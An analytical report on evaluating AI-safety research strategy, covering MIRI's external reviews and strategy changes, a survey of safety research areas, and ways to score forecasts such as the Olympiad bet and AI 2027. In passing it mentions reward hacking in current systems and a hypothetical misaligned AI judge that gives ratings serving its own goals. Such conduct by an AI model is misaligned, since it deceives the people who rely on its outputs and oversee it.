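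MIRI (2016) publicly called the criticisms reasonable and said that it either agreed with them or would need a longer conversation to settle the disagreement. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Nate Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, described the twelve reviewers' assessments as a very valuable record and published MIRI's predictions of what the reviewers would think. MIRI had given an 8% chance that they would call one of the papers good, and a 20% chance for another.

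MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time to understand why the problems mattered. If so, their verdict should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of valuable research of this kind and by 95% of worthless research. A donor who gave MIRI's work a 50% chance of being valuable should then lower that only to about 46% after learning that reviewers were unimpressed. But an organisation that uses this defence every time can dismiss any criticism, so it has to name someone whose bad opinion it would accept as evidence against its work.

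### Dewey's argument and a larger grant

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of agent foundations. He began with the best case he could make for it, which was that people will make many mistakes in designing an AI system if they do not understand in principle how it should reason. On this argument, even small mistakes could be catastrophic, and people may be unable to intervene afterwards. Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that MIRI's mathematics would supply the missing understanding.

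One reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone find or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI, for example, is a formula for a perfect learner with unlimited computing power, but engineers had not used it to make their systems safer. He also noticed that few AI researchers supported MIRI's approach, even among thoughtful ones who cared about alignment. He treated this evidence with some care, because MIRI's work on decision theory had also won few supporters among philosophers, yet he believed it was very good philosophy.

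His other main reason was that he saw a better alternative, which was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This fitted the way AI researchers already worked. He gave a 20% chance that agent foundations, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI in a world with little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% to allow for the other research.

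He thought 10% was enough to justify some support, because hardly anyone else would pay for this work. He also thought MIRI was about the right size for it. Soares replied that basic theory had often been useful to engineers, as probability theory is in machine learning. He expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once, rather than each piece of mathematics to prevent one particular failure.

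In the same year, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, and aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. One reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic. It had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

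Open Philanthropy made the larger grant although most of its advisers' doubts remained. In 2016 it had planned to reassess the research more fully after two years, when it would probably want a stronger case for the research's relevance or some other achievement. It made the grant after one year, and the main new evidence was one person's opinion of a technical result. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if the work was good and very different from everyone else's, it had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

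The more reviewers a funder asks, the less one enthusiastic response should count. Suppose each qualified reviewer has a 20% chance of loving a valuable result and a 5% chance of loving a worthless one. If the funder asks one reviewer, who loves the result, the odds that it is valuable are multiplied by four. If the funder asks twelve reviewers independently, the chance that at least one loves the result is 93% if it is valuable and 46% if it is worthless. Learning only that at least one of them loved it would multiply the odds by about two.

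In the comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI, one reader called the evidence for its research thin and bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. He lost the bet and paid. Because the bet was about a funder's opinion, it did not settle whether the research would help.

### Deep learning since 2016

The advisers' judgement looks sound so far, though their 20 years run until 2036. Ord's median date of 2038 for transformative AI implies a slightly less than even chance that it arrives by 2036. Deep learning is now the basis of the leading AI systems, which developers built without MIRI's theory of logical uncertainty. MIRI itself now gives research a lower priority than policy.

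Dewey's alternative has also done well, at least in that developers adopted it, notably as reinforcement learning from human feedback. He expected that if a lack of basic theory caused serious problems, some would probably appear early, in weaker systems, where researchers could recognise them. The failures found so far, such as reward hacking, have led developers mainly to improve training and monitoring. But Dewey also warned that some failures might not appear until systems became very capable.

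MIRI can interpret the same history differently. In its 2016 appeal, MIRI said it was pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers found methods with a better theoretical basis than existing machine learning. It hoped its ideas would influence how people built the first such systems. If that pessimism was justified, the success of deep learning is bad news, and developers' progress without the theory does not show that they can safely do without it. The advisers were right that the theory would have difficulty influencing this kind of AI, but nobody yet knows whether its absence will matter.

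### A survey of 105 research areas

In a broader review, O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas and asked experts to score each from 1 to 5 on *importance* and *tractability*. The importance score reflected whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score reflected whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

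The survey team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published in the areas concerned, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated an average of about five areas each, so each area had fewer than three raters on average. The team dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. The table shows results for some of the remaining areas.

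| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Finding hidden abilities in models | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |

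Respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. They rated testing interpretability methods highly, which is consistent with the DeepMind team's later change of direction. They thought ARC's first main problem, eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows), was important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. The lowest-ranked theoretical work was mostly about why deep learning works at all, so the ranking gives little direct guidance on MIRI's mathematics.

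The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. It would have ranked third if one of them had given it a 4, and sixth if one had given it a 3. If experts were evenly split between giving an area a 5 and a 4, three chosen at random would all give it a 5 one time in eight. Two of the top fifteen areas also had tractability scores below the cut-off of 4 that the researchers said they applied.

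O'Brien and colleagues report that respondents agreed most about areas involving evaluation, monitoring or detection. They disagreed more about how to put safety measures into practice, especially the security of hardware and infrastructure. Four of the five areas with the strongest agreement were among the top fifteen, but an average score near the top of the scale leaves little room for disagreement. If four people give an average of 4.75, three must have chosen 5 and the other 4.

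People who have published in an area may also overrate it. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check for this. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which is unsurprising because they chose which areas to rate. The definitions also influenced the answers. A programme that needs ten years will score badly if tractability is judged over two years, and someone mainly worried about extinction may rank areas differently from someone worried about a disaster that kills 100 people.

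Respondents gave high scores to research on groups of interacting AI agents more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests they had noticed a real danger, but it does not show that $10 million of research would have prevented the attack.

### What reviewers can judge

The reviewers of MIRI did best on matters they could inspect. Karnofsky could see that MIRI had weak financial controls and few measurable goals. Muehlhauser agreed and made changes, and Karnofsky later thought better of MIRI. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct and say whether it is new, but even this can be difficult in a small field. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for the paper on self-reasoning. Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's technical work rose when one more expert read the paper on logical induction.

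Relevance is much harder to judge because it depends on a future AI system, so reviewers have to rely on assumptions. Open Philanthropy, for example, said its staff and advisers thought safety research was likely to work best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning. Anyone who believes this will think poorly of agent foundations, however good the papers are.

Asking more people who share an assumption does not correct it. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* reviewers provide as much information as

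*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the twelve reviewers of MIRI's papers would be worth fewer than two independent reviewers, and no number of additional ones would raise the total above two. The real correlation is unknown. It was probably lower between the advisers and the outside professors than among the advisers themselves, who were all researchers in computer science and already knew Open Philanthropy's staff.

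The four reviewers' later careers suggest how much a reviewer's own views matter. Olah and Amodei helped to found Anthropic, while Christiano, who tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI, went on to work on theory at ARC. After reading the same five papers, a panel of people like Christiano might have given MIRI a better review than a panel of people like Amodei.

Money can bias a review because researchers who hope for a grant have a reason to be polite to the funder, and a funder that wants a group's help in future has a reason to be generous. MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's assessment before publication, which helps catch factual errors but may also soften the wording. Open Philanthropy reduced some of these problems by keeping the reviewers anonymous and publishing their comments on the finished papers. It could do little about the larger problem that few people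 understood the subject and most of them knew each other.

A director who commissions a review can at least ask about quality and relevance separately, and choose some reviewers who disagree about what advanced AI will be like. They should also ask for predictions with both a probability and a date, so that someone can check them later. Karnofsky gave only a probability, above 90%, that the idea of Friendly AI would prove unimportant, and the advisers gave only a period of 20 years.

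## Testing the forecasts on which a strategy rests

When someone gives a prediction a probability and a date, other people can score it. An organisation can use such scores to test its strategy long before its outcome is known. Staff write down what the strategy assumes, look for events in the next year or two that they and supporters of a rival strategy would predict differently, and record both sides' probabilities. They later check which side's probabilities were closer to what happened.

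For example, colleagues may disagree about whether to improve present safety techniques or work on long-term theory. The first group expects present techniques to keep working as models improve, and the second expects them to break down. They could ask an independent team to try three published techniques on the best model available in a year's time. The test succeeds if at least two techniques detect most of the faults the team has planted. The first group might give this an 80% chance and the second 40%. A success would then double the odds in favour of the first group's assumption, because 80/40 is 2. A failure would triple the odds against it, because 60/20 is 3. If both groups had said 90%, neither result would help the director choose between them.

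The wording of a forecasting question affects whether anyone can later check the answer. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the information is secret or if nobody collects it reliably any more. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a question about a score in 2031 may concern a test that no longer separates good models from better ones.

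They also recommend conditional questions, because a director who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a decision would change that chance. A director could ask how likely a company is to adopt a technique if two people promote it, and how likely if nobody does. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, since the organisation will either assign the two people or not.

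### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. Of all the events to which they give a 70% chance, for instance, about 70% should happen. The *Brier score* measures how far each forecast was from the result:

(*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. People usually average the score over many forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

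Suppose three out of ten events happen. One researcher gave each event a 30% chance and scores 0.21. A colleague gave 60% to five events, including the three that happened, and 0% to the other five, and scores 0.12. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the colleague was better at telling which events were likely.

A count of successes is much less informative. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, rating 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were bold, but poor if they were safe.

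### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. They settled on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI had to be built before the contest and keep to the usual time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, and they staked their credibility rather than money on the outcome.

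In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that the model worked under the students' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no internet or tools. Christiano had written on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would accept a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

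If the two probabilities were exactly 8% and 16%, the gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Someone who had given the two views equal credence should raise their credence in Yudkowsky's from 50% to 67%. Without a gold medal, it would have fallen only to 48%. Christiano expressed this in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit by winning, compared with an eighth of a bit for Christiano.

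Neither man expected the result, which is one reason to treat it as modest evidence. On this one question, Christiano's Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71, where lower is better. Someone with no opinion who said 50% would have scored 0.25. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, one reader gave the result a 30% chance, and another reported betting the market price down from 58% to 40%.

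Even doubling the odds may be too large a change. Another commenter thought they should change by a factor of about 1.05, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds very little. The bet compared forecasts that each man had made after a few hours' thought, and careful work might have shown that their wider views implied different numbers. If those numbers had been 11% and 13%, the gold medal would have raised Yudkowsky's credence from 50% to only 54%.

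Forecasts of unlikely events also take many questions to test. If 16% was the correct probability, a question like this would give an average of about 0.05 bits of evidence in favour of the forecaster who gave it, so it would take about 20 independent questions to expect one bit. The test of safety techniques described above, where the forecasts were 80% and 40%, would give almost half a bit on average if 80% was correct.

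Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden rise in AI abilities from 30% to 50%. A director could also note which decisions would change. In the earlier example of two strategies, improving current techniques had the higher expected value only if the chance of early arrival was above 55%, so a rise from 25% to 40% would not affect the choice.

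### When rival views predict the same near future

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a more surprising prediction. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky had named several outcomes that he thought fit Christiano's view better than his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano did not expect many such programmers either. He was happy to bet on the economy, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end of the world looked close.

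People who expect the main danger only once AI surpasses its supervisors can reply that the years before then will look ordinary. That reply is consistent with their view, but it means they cannot claim that ordinary events confirm their fears. Their confidence has to come from arguments about what happens later.

A strategy usually depends on intermediate steps as well as a forecast of the final outcome. MIRI's policy plan, for example, depends on officials taking the danger seriously and governments starting to negotiate. ARC's plan depends on its mathematics working on trained networks. Two people who both expect catastrophe can disagree about these steps and learn who was right within a few years. If an organisation's staff cannot name any near-term event on which their strategy depends, they should not expect any warning that it is failing.

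### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock, whose study of political experts Kahneman and Klein cited, thinks some reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. A later study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), scored forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated which countries' borders would change.

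The table shows average Brier scores. The last column shows the score from giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where the change occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so it was a demanding standard.

| Question | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
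| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters, who were also highly educated. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that declared nuclear weapons and 9% to countries that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. The specialists were also wrong less often when they gave a country more than a 50% chance at any of the three dates (23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others). Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage.

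These results show that some forecasts 25 years ahead can be useful, but the evidence is weak. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, whereas AI research changes much faster. A possible reason for the difference between the two groups of specialists is that the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics that changes borders. If so, AI experts may predict the growth of computing power better than whether governments will agree to a treaty.

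Accuracy also fell more slowly as forecasts reached further ahead on nuclear weapons, where the specialists were ahead at shorter range. This gives a director some reason to prefer the long-range views of people who do well on near-term questions. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead, apparently because it cancelled out random errors.

In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. The specialists got better scores because nobody did, but they would have got worse scores if someone had. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts catastrophe, because a single outcome cannot show which estimate was closer to the real risk.

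Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend scoring forecasts of disasters by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% have almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, so the more dismissive forecaster receives a clearly larger penalty. But this penalty applies only if the disaster happens and someone survives to do the scoring.

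The study also suggests a simple check on anyone's timelines. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening each year, the chance that it happens within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵀ*

An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 54% chance of happening within 15 years. Forecasters who gave an event a chance of 10% or more in the first five years usually raised that chance too little for the longer periods. A director who says both "5% a year" and "30% within 15 years" should ask whether they expect the yearly chance to fall.

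### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Sarma and colleagues say that AI forecasting still has too few resolved forecasts to show which forecasters are calibrated. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to provide them. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI systems might automate programming and then become superintelligent. In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace.

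The errors went in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports similar results from a separate survey. Its participants expected a best score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%, but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

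The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%. Progress on the length of coding tasks AI could complete was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because an error in the graph published with the scenario made it differ from the underlying model.

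In August 2026, AI Futures Project put progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the forecast pace. It had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the new figure no longer counted the large miss on SWE-bench. This may be reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it makes the two grades hard to compare. AI Futures Project had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up programming in early 2025, which made later progress look further behind. In a reply to a reader, it said this arguably made the grading too harsh.

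The political predictions were less accurate than the technical ones. In the scenario, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026. The forecasters have not heard of this happening and think they probably would have. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. An organisation that plans to influence governments should therefore be careful about treating accurate technical predictions as evidence that its political predictions are also accurate.

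Progress can fall behind the *AI 2027* scenario and still be consistent with an author's own forecast. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030, while the scenario's date was early 2027. The authors' forecasts also became later during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

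Since August, these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This separates technical questions from political ones but makes the forecasts harder to test. If governments or companies slow development and automated coding arrives later than forecast, people will have to argue about how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

Scoring only the final date can hide where a forecast went wrong. Ajeya Cotra used the growth of spending, the falling price of computing power and improvements in algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. A retrospective quoted in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that she was close on the first two. But she had assumed, mainly from one paper about an easy task, that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years,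 the first rate multiplies efficiency by almost 4, and the second by 243.

Two errors can also cancel out. Tetlock and colleagues imagine one forecaster in 1997 who thinks North Korea has a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Another puts those chances at 90% and 20%. Both arrive at an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea, and nobody could tell from that number that they disagree about both probabilities. Two colleagues who both give a strategy an 18% chance of success could likewise disagree about the forecasts behind it.

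Forecasts of timelines are easier to test this way than forecasts of difficulty. Another commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that people can grade predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The test with planted faults only partly solves this problem, because natural faults may differ from planted ones.

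### Predicting a later verdict

Some strategies have few assumptions that anyone can check soon. One proposal for such cases is to forecast a future judgement of the strategy instead of an event. A person or an AI system writes down a recommended strategy today. Everyone involved agrees that an AI will rate it on a numerical scale in ten years, or once a sufficiently trustworthy AI exists. Forecasters then predict the rating, and a director can use their predictions now.

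A better-informed judge could consider the whole strategy, including effects that no single measurement would capture, and could rate the decision separately from its result. But even a very capable judge could not observe what would have happened without the organisation.

A more serious problem is that the judge may exist only if things go well. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a trustworthy judge has a 90% chance of existing if it is easy but only a 10% chance if it is hard. Nine out of ten ratings would come from futures in which alignment was easy. A campaign to halt AI might deserve 9 points if alignment is hard and 2 if it is easy, an average of 5.5. Improving present techniques might deserve 2 points if alignment is hard and 5 if it is easy, an average of 3.5. But an accurate forecaster would expect ratings of only 2.7 for the campaign and 4.7 for the techniques.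 The director would choose the techniques because there would rarely be a rating in the futures where the campaign mattered most.

Forecasters would also be predicting the judge's opinion, which may differ from the truth. If they expect a company to build the judge, they may favour strategies that suit the company. A misaligned AI judge could give ratings that serve its own goals. If forecasters receive no scores for ten years, they have little chance to improve. Traders in the Olympiad market made the related point that people have little reason to tie up money for years to correct a mistaken price.

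A shorter version of the test avoids some of these problems. Forecasters could predict what a panel of reviewers would conclude about each of twenty projects after a hundred hours of study. The director would then commission the full review for two of the projects, chosen at random. Because the forecasters would not know which two, they would have reason to think carefully about all twenty, and within a year the director would begin to see whether their forecasts could replace the reviews. MIRI did something similar in 2016 when it predicted how reviewers would judge its papers. But the forecasts could be no better than the panel's own judgments, and the panel would find relevance as hard to judge as Open Philanthropy's reviewers did.

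## When to change strategy, tested on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

A director should change strategy when the expected gain over the time left is greater than the loss from changing plus the value of waiting to learn more. These quantities are uncertain, but rough estimates can still show which of them the decision depends on.

Suppose an organisation's present strategy produces one unit of useful work a year. A new strategy would produce 1.3 units a year, but the staff would produce nothing for the first 1.5 years while they learned new skills, hired people and made contacts. If AI arrives in *T* years, the new strategy yields 1.3(*T* − 1.5) units and the old one yields *T*. The two are equal when *T* is 6.5, so the change pays only if more than 6.5 years are left. More generally, if the new strategy is *r* times as productive and the change takes *c* years, it pays when

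*T* > *c* × *r* / (*r* − 1)

A new strategy three times as productive as the old one would catch up with it in total output after 2.25 years. One that was just 10% more productive would need 16.5 years, so small improvements are rarely worth a change for anyone who expects advanced AI soon.

Waiting can be better still if the director will soon know more. Suppose ten years are left and the new strategy is equally likely to produce 1.8 units a year or 0.8. The average is again 1.3, so changing now yields about 11 units, compared with 10 for staying. But if a few people could find out within a year which figure is right, the director could keep everyone else on the old work and change only if the new strategy was better. This would yield about 12.3 units on average. If the director learned nothing during the year and the organisation changed anyway, it would lose 0.3 units by waiting.

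In these sums, every unit of work is equally useful, but some research has little value unless somebody finishes it before AI arrives. MIRI abandoned its main research programme in 2020 partly because it doubted it could finish in time.

### Sunk costs, escalation and stopping rules

A *sunk cost* is money or effort an organisation has already spent and cannot get back. It does not appear in the formula because it is the same whatever the director decides. Past work can still help the director estimate how long the remaining work will take. If a team took three years to complete the first of four similar stages, the other three will probably take about nine more years. The team may also lose skills it has built up if it changes fields.

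People find it hard to ignore sunk costs. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer described an experiment in which a university theatre sold season tickets at full price to some customers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. The customers who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same tickets.

*Escalation of commitment* is a related mistake, in which people put more into a failing plan because they chose it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played an executive who gave research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it about $13 million on average. Other students, who believed that somebody else had made the first choice, gave the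 failing division about $9 million. The director of a research organisation may feel more pressure to continue a plan than these students did, because the director has recruited staff and persuaded donors to support it.

Directors can also give up on a strategy too early, because they know its faults from experience and nobody has yet discovered the faults of the new one.

A *stopping rule* helps with both mistakes. It is a condition, written down in advance, for ending or reviewing a line of work. A useful rule includes a date, an observable result, a person to judge it and the action that follows. For example, half of a team might move to other work unless colleagues from another group can use the team's method to find a planted fault by the end of next year.

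Such a rule will sometimes end good research. Suppose a sound programme has a 70% chance of meeting the deadline and a hopeless one has a 20% chance. If the director initially thinks the two equally likely, a missed deadline lowers the chance that the programme is sound from 50% to 27%. The rule would end 80% of hopeless programmes but also 30% of sound ones. A director may prefer to hold a review after a missed deadline, and continue only if someone gives a reason that was not available when the team wrote the rule. Without that condition, the director could keep extending the programme by another year, which was Feyerabend's complaint about Lakatos.

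### MIRI's changes from 2003 to 2013

MIRI has changed its main activity six times, if its 2020 decision to stop one programme and look for another counts as a change.

| Date | New main activity | Main reasons | Kind of reason | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2003 | Making advanced AI safe, instead of building it quickly | Greater intelligence does not guarantee greater morality | Argument | Yes |
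| About 2006 | Building communities and fields of study | Hardly any existed | State of the field | Mostly |
| 2013 | Mathematical research | Nobody else would do it; a buyer for MIRI's conference | Argument and event | Mostly |
| 2017 | Engineering research, largely unpublished | New ideas, more money, faster AI progress | Research result and events | Not the ideas |
| 2020 | Search for a new plan | Progress too slow | Research result | No |
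| 2023 | Policy and communications | Less hope for research, more public interest | Events and judgement | Only the public interest |

MIRI did not need an experiment to make its 2003 change. An outsider could have challenged the supposed link between intelligence and morality in 2000, since David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone does not give anyone their goals. MIRI's mistake suggests that an organisation should ask outside critics to attack its basic assumptions first, when doing so takes only some of the critics' time.

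From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly tried to establish communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning in general. Its work included rationality training and the Singularity Summit conference. MIRI's later account of this period gives these aims but no argument or event that prompted the change. An outsider could have confirmed that few people were working on AI risk, and later counted the conference's attendees. It would have been much harder to tell whether the attendees reduced the risk.

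MIRI then gave up most of this work (MIRI 2013). A separate organisation took over the rationality training, and Singularity University bought the Summit. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI decided to reduce public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI provisionally decided to reduce its outreach before the planning. The outreach part of its *2013 in Review* dates the decision to mid-2012, when MIRI entered negotiations over Singularity University's offer to buy the conference. The reduction depended on the sale, which was completed that December. The offer made the change easier, because MIRI could sell the conference instead of closing it. The outside advisers may still have improved the plan, but their agreement is weaker evidence for the decision because MIRI had already provisionally made it.

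The case for mathematics depended partly on what other people were doing. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one MIRI participant said MIRI had to start making technical progress because nobody else would. He also expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the research. An outsider could check the first reason by looking for other groups doing such work. The second is harder to test, and it could justify almost any research programme, since people usually learn something by working on a problem.

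The first results were encouraging by MIRI's own measure. The research part of *2013 in Review* estimates that it produced about as much public Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI's director wrote that he was more confident that the organisation was heading in the right direction. He planned to leave most outreach to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, and to individuals such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

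MIRI's higher output after the change showed that its staff could do this kind of research, but output would have risen even if the mathematics was irrelevant to AI safety. The growth of other outreach groups was better evidence for withdrawing from outreach, because it meant that less would go undone without MIRI. In 2016 the outside reviewers doubted the relevance of the mathematics, not MIRI's ability to produce it.

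### The engineering programme of 2017

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes the aim of MIRI's mathematics as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI did not think the mathematics would directly tell engineers how to build a safe AI. Soares's example of deconfusion was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn concepts that remove the confusion. Soares thought that people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

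The new programme had the same goal, but researchers would work towards it by building software to test their intuitions. They would also look for an alternative to gradient descent, which improves a neural network's performance through many small adjustments. They wanted a method that produced systems people could understand and align from the start. It did not have to be as fast or as easy to use as ordinary machine learning, and Soares warned that it would not be classifying images any time soon.

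MIRI (2017) also set out how it expected such research to lead to a good future. Understanding AI better would help researchers steer the field towards designs that people can align. A careful project with a lead over its competitors would use one of these designs to build an AI with only the abilities it needed, then use that AI to develop technology that ended the period of greatest danger. Humanity would then have time to decide what future it wanted. MIRI worked only on the first step. It did not believe that any existing project met its conditions for the careful one, so even if its research had succeeded completely, there might have been no suitable project to use it.

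MIRI had three reasons for the change. Its researchers had new ideas that seemed to be working. It had more money, including a donation of about $1 million and a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy. Recent progress in machine learning had also alarmed many of the staff. Outsiders could confirm the funding and the progress in machine learning, but only MIRI could see how well the ideas were working.

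One claim, about how fast MIRI could grow, did have visible consequences. Earlier research had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares thought that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new programme, so MIRI could grow faster. It planned to hire about ten researchers over 2018 and 2019, mostly software engineers. It had added two after a year and three by May 2019, and MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) forecast six to eight by the end of the year. The slow hiring was a warning about the growth plan, but it was little evidence about the quality of the research.

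MIRI's descriptions of the programme became less optimistic over the next two years. In November 2018, Soares wrote that none of the staff expected the research to die soon. In May 2019, MIRI called 2018 a great year. That December, it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, it announced that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

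### The decision to stop in 2020

The main reason Soares gave in 2020 was that he thought the team was moving too slowly for how soon AI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. This was the right kind of reason because it compared the time the work needed with the time left. But it depended on estimates of the team's rate of progress, which outsiders could not check, and of AI's arrival date, on which they disagreed by decades.

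MIRI handled some of the decision well. Its leaders publicly admitted the failure after about three years and did not cite the money already spent as a reason to continue. Many staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory, and a few tried to rescue the projects. MIRI noted that these attempts would take time away from finding a better plan. Other staff moved to new experiments or left.

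The pandemic may have helped the institute decide to leave its 2017 programme. In 2020 many of its researchers moved together to quieter places outside Berkeley, where they reported shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction. They counted leaving the programme as the biggest change. If the move did cause that decision, an annual retreat to discuss whether to continue the programme might have produced it earlier.

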